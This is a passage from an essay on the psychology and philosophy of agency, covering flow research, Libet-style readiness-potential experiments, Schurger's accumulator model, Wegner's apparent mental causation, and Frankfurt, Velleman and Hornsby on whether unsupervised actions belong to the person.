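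Csikszentmihalyi and his colleague Jeanne Nakamura defined the loss of self-awareness in flow as losing awareness of oneself as a social actor, which is a form of reflective self-awareness. This definition mostly removes the conflict, because a surgeon can stop thinking about her colleagues' opinion of her and still feel that the scalpel is going where she wants it to. *Flow and intuition* (Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues, 2025) describes the sense of control as always knowing what to do next, which doesn't require thinking about oneself either.

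Reports of flow therefore support a modest version of the experience claim, that skilled people can act without thinking of themselves as being in control. They count against a stronger version, that people in flow have no feeling of control at all. It is less clear whether people in flow keep some faint awareness of being the one who acts. Waterman (2022) calls this a central controversy among philosophers, and a remark like "I lost myself" is compatible with either answer. Bannister's remark doesn't settle the mechanism claim either, since his unknown force could have been a central executive that he didn't notice.

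### Pagers and questionnaires

To measure how often flow happens, which interviews about people's best moments cannot show, Csikszentmihalyi's team gave people electronic pagers that went off at random times during the day. At each signal, people wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. Because the signals were random, the share of responses reporting a state should roughly match the share of time people spent in it. In a passage quoted by Claremont Graduate University (2000), Csikszentmihalyi reasoned that someone who reported flow in one response out of ten probably spent a tenth of their life in something like it.

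His laboratory collected about 70,000 of these reports from some 2,300 people, according to *Finding Flow*. People reported flow in favourite activities such as gardening and bowling, but also while driving and, surprisingly often, at work. They very rarely reported it while watching television.

Researchers commonly count a moment as flow when a person rates both the challenge and their own skill above their personal average. If each rating is above average half the time and the two are unrelated, a quarter of all moments will qualify, whatever the person felt. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the “Flow” Experience*, notes that this approach often classifies 25 per cent or more of daily life as flow, although Csikszentmihalyi had described flow as rare and memorable.

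A different problem with questionnaires is that a high flow score is poor evidence that anyone has lost awareness of themselves. The widely used Flow State Scale has 36 items covering all nine components. People answer on a five-point scale after an activity, and researchers usually average the answers. Someone who gave the top score for eight components and the bottom score for loss of self-consciousness would still average about 4.6 out of 5. Abuhamdeh reports that loss of self-consciousness and the merging of action and awareness are only weakly related to overall flow in studies of such questionnaires. He suggests that people may notice these two only when they are very deeply absorbed, and that most studies capture few such moments.

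Abuhamdeh examined 42 studies from the previous five years and found 24 different ways of defining and scoring flow. Most treated flow as a matter of degree, and a few treated it as a state that people are either in or not in. Five inferred it entirely from challenge and skill. Only one used a questionnaire that describes flow and asks people whether they have ever felt anything similar.

Seventeen of the studies left out enjoyment. Some researchers assume that people who lose self-awareness cannot feel emotions. Abuhamdeh replies that people need self-awareness to recognise and label an emotion, but not to have one, and points out that babies feel many emotions before they have a sense of self. Similarly, a player might feel control without thinking, at that moment, that the control is hers.

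Abuhamdeh wants researchers to reserve the word "flow" for a rare, highly enjoyable state and to call ordinary absorption "task involvement", though he admits that there is probably no sharp boundary. Researchers who tried to draw one gave people a flow questionnaire after physical activity such as a training session and concluded that 54 per cent had been in flow, a figure he finds suspiciously high.

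Researchers still have not agreed on a measure of flow. *The flow experience*, a Polish study from 2025, tests a newer scale built around absorption, effortless control and intrinsic reward. Loss of self-consciousness is no longer a separate component. Other researchers continue to use a single continuous score. In *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, from 2026, answers to eight of the nine flow questions correlated well. The exception was a question about whether people had thought of nothing else during the task.

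### A game at seven speeds

Vuorre and Metcalfe expected flow and the feeling of control to rise and fall together, as they should if feeling in control is part of flow. According to a widely accepted theory of the sense of agency, the brain predicts the sensory results of each movement and compares them with what happens, and people feel in control when the two match. When action is effortless and meets no resistance, the predicted and actual results seem to match perfectly.

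Vuorre and Metcalfe used a computer game in which Xs and Os scroll down the screen for 20 seconds. The player moves a cursor with a mouse to catch the Xs and avoid the Os. Each player had three turns at each of seven speeds. In an earlier study with the same game, players had felt the most flow at medium speeds. In Vuorre and Metcalfe's first experiment, 14 students rated how much control they had felt. In the second, 25 students rated control after one set of 21 games and flow, or "being in the zone", after another.

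In both cases, players felt less in control as the game got faster, whereas flow first rose and then fell. The coefficients from the second experiment roughly estimate these effects for games in which players thought they had done equally well. From the slowest speed to the fastest, control fell by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Flow rose by about 24 points from the slowest speed to the fifth, then dropped by about 6. Players who felt more in control on average also tended to report less flow.

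Players' ratings of control seemed to depend on the proportion of Xs they caught, and their ratings of flow on the total number. In a very slow game, a player might catch all three or four Xs that appeared and feel fully in control without being at all absorbed.

So flow is not simply a strong sense of agency, though people in flow had not lost that sense. Flow peaked at the fifth speed, where players' sense of control was only about 8 points lower than at the slowest speed. Joessel, Pichon and Bavelier (2023), in *A video-game-based method to induce states of high and low flow*, warn that players may stop concentrating when researchers compare very different levels of difficulty. Boredom could therefore explain much of the low flow in the slow games, but not why players felt most in control there.

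The experiment also provides less evidence about losing oneself than it might seem to, because the instructions did not mention losing awareness of oneself. They described flow as absorption, enjoyment and a feeling that everything is going your way, and quoted the footballer Pelé, who felt he could dribble through anyone on the other team. By Abuhamdeh's standard, 20 seconds of an unfamiliar game would seldom produce flow.

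By contrast, in a 2008 study of the game Tetris, Keller and Blomann found that people who generally believe outcomes depend on their own efforts were more prone to flow. Vuorre and Metcalfe suggest that this general belief may have little to do with how much control someone feels in a particular game.

### Flow as information

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that flow depends on how much a person's means reveal about their ends. By a means, they mean a state that someone brings about in pursuit of a goal, such as hitting a bullseye. The end is the outcome, such as winning a prize. They measure the link between the two by their mutual information, which is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person can expect to lose by seeing how the means turned out:

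I(M;E) = Σ p(m,e) × log₂ [ p(m,e) / ( p(m) × p(e) ) ]

The sum covers every combination of a means m and an outcome e, and p(m,e) is the probability that both occur. According to the theory, more mutual information produces more flow.

Suppose a dart player hits the bullseye half the time, and always wins a prize for a hit and never for a miss. A hit and a prize occur together with probability 1/2. Each has a probability of 1/2 on its own, and the product of those is 1/4, so the fraction in the formula is 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is 2, and log₂ 2 is 1. A miss with no prize gives the same result. The other two combinations never happen and add nothing. The total is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1, or 1 bit, the most anyone can learn from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

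Now suppose the organiser ignores the dart and tosses a coin to decide who gets a prize. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, which is also the product of the separate probabilities. The fraction is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the total is 0 bits. The player learns nothing about the prize from where the dart lands. A slot machine whose symbols had no connection with its payouts would also score 0 bits, and Melnikoff and colleagues expect that few people would find it absorbing.

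Most games fall somewhere in between:

| Chance of a hit | Chance of a prize after a hit | Chance of a prize after a miss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Easy and hard games both score lower than an even contest because the player can usually guess the result in advance. So the theory accounts for some of what Csikszentmihalyi said about matching challenge to skill. It also makes the bolder prediction that, other things being equal, someone who succeeds 80 per cent of the time will feel as much flow as someone who succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

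In the main experiments by Melnikoff and colleagues, people tried to press the space bar before a tile vanished. The tile stayed for either 250 milliseconds, too short for almost anyone, or 750 milliseconds, which is easy. Players thought they were sometimes a little too slow, but the researchers had fixed the success rate beforehand. The researchers also told players how likely a ten-cent jackpot was after a success and after a failure. In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, flow rose with mutual information. Neither average winnings nor the balance of challenge and skill explained the effect.

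Players in these games also felt more in control when mutual information was higher, so the third experiment separated the two. Players succeeded half the time and always won the jackpot when they did. Failure cost nothing in one version, two cents in another, and either nothing or two cents at random in a third. The third version carried 1.5 bits and the others 1 bit each. Flow was about 0.3 points higher in the third version on a nine-point scale, and did not differ significantly between the other two. Feelings of control could not explain this pattern.

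In the fourth experiment, 941 people either played the tile game or watched it, and mutual information predicted flow only for those who played. In the fifth, 397 people played rock-paper-scissors (1.58 bits of mutual information) and odds and evens (1 bit) against a computer that chose at random. Their flow scores were about 0.6 points higher in rock-paper-scissors, although trying harder could not improve their chances in either game. So mutual information seems to matter only when people act themselves, but they can become absorbed even when they have no real control over the result.

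The last of these results is less decisive than it looks, because rock-paper-scissors has more possible outcomes than odds and evens, and variety alone might make a game more absorbing. The same objection applies to the third experiment but not to the first two, in which every version had the same two outcomes, so the first two are better evidence for the theory. All five experiments come from one team, and an independent test with a real skill, such as playing an instrument, would be much harder for the theory to pass.

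Melnikoff and colleagues accept that other things contribute to flow and that people may see the means and ends of the same activity differently. They measured flow by asking players how immersive, engaging and engrossing a game was, and in some experiments how addictive or absorbing. They did not ask whether players had lost awareness of themselves, so their theory is one of absorption. They think the brain must estimate mutual information by some shortcut, since calculating it exactly would be unmanageable for most real activities. Either a central executive or many separate processes could make that estimate, so the theory does not favour the mechanism claim.

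*The Neuroscientific Basis of Flow* (2024) tests a rival idea, that flow depends on how fast people are improving. In a task where they had to hit targets, people reported more flow and less distraction when they were making more progress. Palomäki, Tammi and colleagues, in *The link between flow and performance is moderated by task experience*, similarly point to evidence that flow depends less on how well people perform than on how far their performance departs from what they expected. Learning is unlikely to explain the results of the tile game, since players could not improve their success rate. But it may matter a great deal to a guitarist, who can't be sure a risky phrase will work, hears at once whether it has, and gets better at judging the next one.

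## 1983 onward: when a decision begins and who seems to make it

People's reports of how much control they felt over an action don't show whether they felt themselves decide before or after the brain began preparing to act. The physiologist Benjamin Libet found a way to compare the two times. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), he, Gleason and colleagues concluded that the brain starts preparing a spontaneous movement about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to make it.

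### The spot on the clock

Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965 that the voltage at the top of the head slowly becomes more negative for a second or more before people make a self-paced movement. This change is called the readiness potential. It is usually too small to pick out in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

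In Libet's experiment, students watched a spot of light circle a small round screen once every 2.56 seconds. They waited for one full turn and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, Libet also asked them to let the urge appear by itself, without planning when to move. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first noticed wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. Each series consisted of 40 movements. Five students produced usable results.

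| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planned movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series with no planned movements | 535 ms |
| Student first notices wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student notices moving | 86 ms |

These times depend on the students' reports, so Libet also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random moments and asked when they felt them. On average, they reported feeling the pulses 47 milliseconds before they occurred. If they made the same error about their urges, the urges came about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge. In the last row of the table, the students reported moving before their muscles had done anything. Perhaps people notice the brain's command to move before they feel the movement.

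Haggard and Libet later argued that the conscious intention could have caused the brain's preparation if it had come before the readiness potential. Because it came afterwards, they concluded that it must be a result of brain activity and not the cause. But an urge that results from brain activity can still help cause the movement a fifth of a second later. Libet thought people could use this interval to veto a movement, and some students reported urges that they had stopped. He also left open whether people consciously initiate actions they have deliberated about.

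In one sense the students had already decided to move before any readiness potential appeared, as *The performance of mind* pointed out in 2026. They had agreed to take part and knew which movement to make, so only the exact moment was left to decide.

Even if Libet was right, his result would not support the mechanism claim. An unconscious central executive could have started the preparation, and the student would have found out a third of a second later.

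### A threshold and some noise

Libet assumed that something in the brain initiates the movement when the readiness potential begins. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that nothing needs to. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to reach a threshold. They call this process a leaky stochastic accumulator:

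dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

- x is the level of activity, and dx is its change over a short interval of time, dt.
- I is a constant push towards moving. People in these experiments know that they should move before too long.
- k is the leak, which pulls activity down more strongly the higher it gets.
- dW is random noise. It is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, multiplied by the square root of dt.
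- c sets how large the noise is.

Schurger and colleagues set the push I at 0.11, the leak k at 0.5, the noise level c at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.298. Without noise, activity would settle where the push and the leak cancel out, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22. This is below the threshold, so in the model people move only when noise carries the activity the rest of the way.

The original simulations used steps of a thousandth of a second, but steps of a tenth of a second are easier to follow. In each step, the push and the leak together change x by (0.11 − 0.5x) × 0.1. The noise adds a random number multiplied by 0.1 × √0.1, or about 0.032. Suppose x starts at 0.22 and the random numbers are +1.2, −0.8, +1.4 and +1.0.

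| Step | x before | Push and leak | Noise | x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.000 | +0.038 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.258 | −0.002 | −0.025 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.231 | −0.001 | +0.044 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 0.274 | −0.003 | +0.032 | 0.303 |

In the fourth step the activity passes the threshold of 0.298 and the person moves. If the last random number had been −1.0, the activity would have fallen to 0.240 and the person would have stayed still, even though the first three steps were the same. Schurger and colleagues therefore use the word "decision" only for the moment when the activity crosses the threshold.

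### A slope that nothing started

According to the model, the readiness potential slopes smoothly for a second or more, even though the activity behind it wanders at random, because of how researchers select their recordings. They start from a movement and look backwards, so they average only stretches of activity that ended at the threshold.

A coin-tossing game shows the effect. A player starts at zero, adds one for heads, subtracts one for tails, and finishes on reaching 3. Five tosses can come out in 32 ways, and in exactly three of them the score first reaches 3 on the fifth toss. Each of the three includes a single tail:

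| Position of the tail | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Toss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average climbs slowly at first and then steeply, much as the readiness potential does, even though the coin was fair throughout. Averaging all 32 sequences would give a flat line at zero. The first toss did not determine that the player would finish at the fifth.

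Libet had considered an explanation of this kind in 1983. He replied that some consistent bias would have to set in when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still have initiated the act before the person knew about it. But in the coin game the average slopes upwards without any change in the coin, so the slope doesn't require a new bias to set in. Schurger's model does include a bias towards moving, but it is constant from the start of the trial.

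Schurger and colleagues chose the values in their equation to match how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential in 14 people (r² = 0.96). They placed the threshold crossing about 150 milliseconds before the button press, which is also when participants reported the urge to move. If they are right, the brain decides at about the time the person feels the urge, and Libet's gap between the two disappears.

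They then tested a new prediction by playing clicks at random moments and telling people to press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts all the time, people should respond faster when a click comes while that activity is near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow more negative voltages than the slowest third, even though people could not predict the clicks. The fast responses were not concentrated late in the trials, so people were not simply getting readier as they waited.

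As Schurger and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that the readiness potential could reflect random activity. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain recordings varied less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approached, and that the model could reproduce this only if the noise going into it also decreased. Something may therefore steady the activity beforehand, which would be a modest kind of supervision. Even if the readiness potential does reflect random activity, it would still help to predict an action, as the review *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out, just as a score of 2 in the coin game makes an early finish more likely.

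### Choices with something at stake

Flexing a wrist at an arbitrary moment is a poor model for a decision like choosing a career, so Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). Eighteen people repeatedly saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In the deliberate condition, they chose which charity should receive $1,000. In the arbitrary condition, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

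People averaged 2.3 seconds on deliberate choices and 1.0 second on arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, and their arbitrary choices did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. In the last second before the key press, the voltage fell nearly seven times as steeply for arbitrary choices as for deliberate ones. The difference remained when Maoz and colleagues compared each person's slower arbitrary choices with their faster deliberate ones, so the extra thinking time probably does not explain it. The evidence that deliberate choices have no readiness potential is weaker. The first analysis could not distinguish between a small one and none, and 5 of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope when they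 deliberated.

Maoz and colleagues explain the result with two races between the left and right keys. One race, determined mainly by the values of the charities, settles deliberate choices. The other, determined mainly by random noise, settles arbitrary choices, and the electrode at the top of the head mostly picks up this second race. If this is right, Libet's experiment is weak evidence about the choices for which people hold one another responsible. Neither race needs a chooser, which fits the mechanism claim. But Maoz and colleagues assume that the appropriate race determines the choice in each condition, and don't explain how the brain switches between them.

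### Balloons, tones and typed words

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested parts of both findings. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2026), Fong, Garrett and colleagues asked 49 adults to collect balloons for an imaginary party. On free trials, a balloon showed two colours, and people pressed a key once they had chosen one. On forced trials, it showed one colour, and they pressed the same key once they had settled on it. Two brain signals generally built up faster when people answered faster, but each reached about the same level just before the key press regardless of speed, as expected if a decision happens at a threshold. At that point, neither signal differed reliably between free and forced choices.

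So a free choice seems to build up in much the same way as recognising a colour, although choosing a balloon is a minor decision. Fong and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which deliberate actions had larger readiness potentials than arbitrary ones, the opposite of the charity result. The charity result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, replaced Libet's clock with a tone that sounded at random moments. When people heard it, they had to stop themselves from pressing a key and then say whether they had been preparing to press it. An earlier experiment with such interruptions had found a readiness potential before "yes" answers but not before "no" answers, as if people were aware of the preparation.

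Gavenas and colleagues suspected that this difference came from movements that people could no longer stop. When they excluded the trials in which people pressed the key anyway within a fifth of a second of the tone, the difference disappeared, and the remaining data favoured no difference by about 11 to 1. The difference returned when they added those trials back.

They also simulated several explanations. The traditional one, in which the readiness potential begins with an unconscious decision, predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" trials that they had not found. Schurger's random accumulator fitted best, provided that people based their answers on how the activity changed in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If so, people's answers about what they were preparing to do depend partly on what their brains did after the tone. This is only suggestive, because a simulation can show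 that people might answer this way, but not that they do.

In *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026), people typed words from a category such as animals. At random moments between words, the experimenters asked whether they had been about to type another word and, if so, which one. The experiment draws on a model with two thresholds for awareness. A low level of activity is enough for people to report an intention if asked, but they notice it unprompted only at a higher level. On this model, Libet's clock measures when activity reaches the higher threshold, so it misses any earlier intention that his participants could have reported if asked.

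Random activity may not fully explain the readiness potential either. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) recorded 36 people pressing a button at times they chose, and varied how predictable the sensory result was. They concluded that the readiness potential reflects what people expect their action to bring about, which pure noise could not do. The two accounts might still be compatible, since an expected outcome could alter the push towards moving while noise settled the exact moment.

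### Taking credit for the swan

People usually feel that they started their own movements, whatever actually started them. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people infer this from three cues: they have a thought just before the action, the thought fits the action, and they see no other likely cause. If the wind moved a branch each time a woman thought of it moving, she would soon feel that she was moving it. Wegner argued that people come to feel they have willed their own actions in the same way, and called this theory apparent mental causation.

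In his main experiment, a student and an assistant who posed as another student moved a computer mouse together by resting their fingers on a board attached to it. The cursor travelled over pictures of small objects, and the pair stopped it every half minute or so. After each stop, the student rated how far they had personally intended it. On some trials, the assistant had secret instructions to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" through headphones thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

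Students claimed more intention when they heard the word one or five seconds beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or afterward. So a well-timed thought can make people take some credit for a choice that somebody else made. The students had undivided brains, but their mistake was similar to that of the split-brain patient who cited the chicken shed to explain choosing the shovel.

Philosophers such as Alfred Mele and Eddy Nahmias object that the experiment shows much less than Wegner's phrase "illusion of conscious will" suggests. The students shared control of the mouse and had little evidence of who was controlling it, and even the best-timed words produced ratings not far above the middle of the scale. People misjudge distances in fog, but this doesn't show that they can never judge distance correctly. Wegner's cues may normally be reliable because intentions usually cause actions.

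Mele cites evidence that conscious intentions affect what people do. In one study, women who intended to examine their breasts in the following month wrote down when and where they would do it, and all of them did. Among women with the same intention who had not written this down, only about half did. This is good evidence that forming a specific plan makes a difference, but not that the conscious experience of forming it does. The result is compatible with Wegner's more careful claim that people infer the feeling of having willed an action, and that the inference can be wrong.

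### A character in the brain's model of itself

Wegner explains when people take credit for an action, but not why they assume there is someone inside them to take it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brains learn, offers an explanation that starts with the brain constantly learning to predict what will happen next. A stone soon stops surprising someone who handles it. People can't predict the static on a television screen, but they don't need to, so they stop attending to it. A live mouse, however, keeps doing things that are both important and hard to predict.

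Byrnes thinks the brain treats this unpredictability as a property of the mouse itself, a kind of inner force. The brain also learns that unpredictable movements can have predictable outcomes, and it represents this pattern as wanting. For example, a man reaching for his coffee might move his arm in many ways, but the cup nearly always ends up at his lips.

It then finds the same pattern in its own activity. An appealing idea comes up, and a plan for carrying it out follows. The person can often foresee where the plan will lead, but not its details. The brain's model of itself therefore comes to include something with an inner force that wants things. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. People credit it with their deliberate actions and the desires they approve of. They think of reflexes and unwelcome urges as coming from outside it, although the brain produces all of these.

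Knobe and Nichols reported that people find mechanical theories of decision disturbing, and Byrnes's account suggests why. If people think of the Active Self as unpredictable by nature, they cannot also picture it as a mechanism. However, the account rests on general ideas about learning and has no experiment of its own like Wegner's.

Byrnes concludes that the Active Self corresponds to nothing real, which seems too strong. Deliberate actions and reflexes arise differently, and the concept may track that difference even if it describes it badly. It might, for example, track Ismael's self-governing person, whose judgements draw on the whole brain. Byrnes has a better case against a little decider inside the head, and he explains why so many people would believe in one even if the mechanism claim were true.

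### Thoughts that nobody is directing

Metzinger (2013) argues in *The myth of cognitive agency* that people seldom deserve credit for their thoughts, though they usually claim it, as they do for their movements. He defines "mental autonomy" as the ability to control one's own mental functions, such as attention, planning and reasoning, and claims that people lack it for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives.

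Metzinger's criterion for a mental action is whether the person could stop it. Someone doing a sum in their head can break off, so the sum is a mental action. Someone lost in a daydream cannot decide to end it without first noticing it, and by then the daydream has stopped or turned into something they are doing on purpose. According to Metzinger, the brain's representation of itself as directing thought and attention collapses when the mind starts to wander. Thinking then continues as a subpersonal process, which goes on in a person without the person doing it.

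Even regaining control may be less active than it seems. A woman meditating might say she realised she was daydreaming and turned her attention back to her breathing. Metzinger suggests that the realisation may sometimes just happen, and that she describes it afterwards as something she did.

His evidence comes from research on mind wandering and dreams. In the best-known study of mind wandering, Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. In 47 per cent of the samples, they were. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours would spend about 7.5 of them mind wandering. Adding two hours of dreams gives 9.5 hours without control out of 18 conscious hours, or 53 per cent.

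Metzinger's estimate of two thirds looks too high, because to get close to it he would have to count nearly the whole night as conscious. Even 47 per cent may be too high for his purpose, because it would count someone who deliberately plans dinner while walking home as thinking about something else. But even half would be enough to refute the idea that a self directs everything a person consciously thinks, though not the more modest idea, which Metzinger accepts, that people sometimes step in to end a violent fantasy or return to a sum. He ascribes this power of veto to the whole person, not to the brain.

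### Feeling that a decision is one's own

In most experiments on the sense of agency, researchers test whether people feel that they moved a hand or that pressing a button produced a sound, not whether they feel that they made a decision. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, calls the first two experiences action-level and outcome-level agency. She proposes that researchers separately measure decision-level agency, the experience of originating a decision and committing oneself to it.

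A man who decides not to send an angry email may feel in control of that decision without moving at all. Someone who presses a button under orders may feel in full control of the finger but not of the decision. Kong cites evidence that coercion reduces some measures of agency even when people carry out the action normally. She also points to people with schizophrenia who feel that someone else is putting thoughts into their minds, even though their movements may be normal. She argues that the distinction between control over decisions and control over movements matters more now because generative AI can influence people while they are still making up their minds.

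Researchers do not yet have a good measure of the experience of agency. One common indirect test relies on people's tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. But Kong notes that the predictability of the effect, or where people direct their attention, can also make the interval seem shorter. The results often don't match how much control people say they felt.

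The balloon experiment by Fong and colleagues suggests one way to start separating the sense of making a decision from the sense of controlling a movement. People pressed the same key on free and forced trials, so they controlled the movement equally well on both. If they also rated how far each decision had been their own, any difference between the ratings could hardly come from the movement. The ratings would still measure only how deciding feels, and that feeling can be mistaken. Wegner's students felt some responsibility for stopping on the swan even though someone else had forced the stop.

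## 1992 onward: whether an unsupervised action is still the agent's own

The mistake of Wegner's students shows that an action is not a person's own just because it feels that way. Many philosophers have tried to explain ownership by how a person relates to the motives behind the action. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this relation in 1971, but it has difficulty with people who act without thinking about their motives, like the guitarist in mid-solo.

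### Caring which desire wins

Frankfurt distinguished desires to do something from desires about desires, which he called second-order desires. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to feel a craving for a drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting to take the drug. If she also wanted the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

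Frankfurt then imagined two addicts who crave a drug and also want to stay off it. The first sides with his desire to stay off it, so when he gives in, he can say with some justification that the craving moved him against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, does not care which desire wins, though he may feel pulled both ways and may be clever about getting the drug. Frankfurt also counted animals and very young children as wantons, and thought that a wanton is not a person in the full sense.

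Frankfurt allowed that adults also act wantonly some of the time. The absorbed guitarist wants the chorus to build, but she isn't forming a view about whether that desire should guide her. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that the guitarist still has such views when she isn't thinking about them, just as she still knows her own address. That seems fair, but it means that the playing must be hers because of attitudes she isn't consulting.

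Gary Watson raised a more general difficulty. People can feel as detached from a second-order desire as from an ordinary one, and if a third desire has to endorse the second, the regress that Ryle found in acts of will starts again. Watson suggested looking at what people value instead. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, Velleman replied that people can be alienated from their values too. For example, a man might still feel that resting on a Sunday afternoon is shameful while regarding this as his father's opinion and not his own.

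### Looking for the agent among the causes

Velleman thought the problem was more basic than Frankfurt had realised. In the standard causal theory of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman objected that nobody in this account does anything. Events happen inside a person, but the person seems to take no part in them. Philosophers now call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

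Velleman's example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The man's remarks grow sharper until the two part in anger. Later he realises that he had wanted to end the friendship for some time, and that this unnoticed desire had sharpened his remarks. The desire caused what he said, as the standard theory requires, but he might well protest that his resentment was speaking and not him. Velleman concluded that the theory works fairly well for people who are addicted, exhausted or at odds with themselves, but leaves out what a person contributes when fully engaged.

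Speaks points out that Velleman, like defenders of the standard theory, wanted to explain the agent's contribution in terms of mental states and events, but thought the theory had missed a state. He did not want to add a soul or any other special kind of cause. The missing state has to review motives and back some against others, as agents do. It must also be a state people cannot stand back from, or they could be alienated from it as well. Velleman's candidate was the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he also described as the desire to do what makes sense to oneself. Someone who questions even this desire is looking for a reason to keep it or drop it, and so is already acting on it.

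Suppose, using invented numbers, that a smoker's craving has a strength of 6 and his concern for his health a strength of 4. Without any other influence, the craving wins. If he judges that his health is the better reason, the desire to act on reasons might add 3 to the strength of that concern, which then wins by 7 to 6. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system influences a schema in much the same way. The agent's contribution is one more influence on a competition, so Velleman's theory doesn't need a central executive, but Velleman would still have to explain how the smoker reaches his judgement.

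Speaks points out that the proposal could mean a desire to act for some reason or other, or a desire to act for the best reason. Perhaps nobody can lose the first without ceasing to be an agent, but it can't settle a conflict. The smoker has a reason to light up, since he would enjoy it, so the extra 3 could go to either side. The second desire could settle the conflict, but plenty of people stop caring about the best reasons and go on acting. I think this objection succeeds, because Velleman needed a single desire that people cannot lose and that can also settle conflicts, and neither desire meets both requirements.

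### A person in a coat

In *Agency and Alienation* (2004), Jennifer Hornsby argues that Velleman should never have looked for the agent among the workings of a mind. On her view, agents are human beings, and an action is somebody's doing something on purpose. Anyone who has identified such an action has already found an agent, and has no gap to fill with a special mental state. She adds that such a state would bring "too little too late". It would be too little because only whole people act, and too late because the person was already involved in the wanting and thinking that led up to the action.

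Hornsby traces the mistake back to Hume. Anatomists had taught Hume that an act of will first affects the "animal spirits", a fluid that physiologists of his day believed ran through the nerves, and that the arm moves only after a chain of further events. Hume drew the odd conclusion that people have real power only over the animal spirits and cannot, strictly, move their own arms. Hornsby imagines a woman called Jane who receives a complete account of the electrical and chemical events behind an arm movement, with no mention of the organism they happen in. Jane would understand how an arm comes to rise but not what it is for someone to raise an arm deliberately, and more detail about nerve cells would not help her.

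On Hornsby's own account, someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, in doing so exercises her capacity to raise it, and it goes up because she tries. If a neuroscientist detects her attempt and lifts the arm by remote control, she has not raised it, because the neuroscientist has pre-empted her capacity. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, since it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise an arm, but she doesn't think a useful account has to break action down into something else.

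Hornsby's best argument concerns a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office, buys an evening paper and catches the bus home. The woman hardly deliberates, expresses no deep values and shows no particular self-control or self-knowledge. Yet nothing is wrong with her as an agent, and nobody would attribute the trip to her habits instead of to her. Most people act like this for most of the day, but Velleman's contrast between defective action and action at its fullest leaves no room for it. Hornsby suggests thinking of full agency as an ideal made up of many capacities, which people can have without using them all at once.

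This removes one reason for denying that unsupervised actions belong to the person. Hornsby is less helpful about borderline cases. In anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury, a hand may unbutton a shirt that its owner is trying to button. Hornsby says that the hand's movements do not exercise the owner's capacity, which must be right. But a hand undoing a button looks exactly like an exercise of that capacity, and explaining why it isn't one requires an account of how a person is normally connected to their movements. The nerve impulses that puzzled Jane are relevant to that account.

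### The ballet and the dancers

In *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, Wallace tries to keep both mental events and the person in the account of action. He starts from a dilemma. If mental events do all the causing, the agent can seemingly cause her action only by being identical to those events or by adding something to them. But a person is not a set of events, and if she adds something, the events don't do all the causing.

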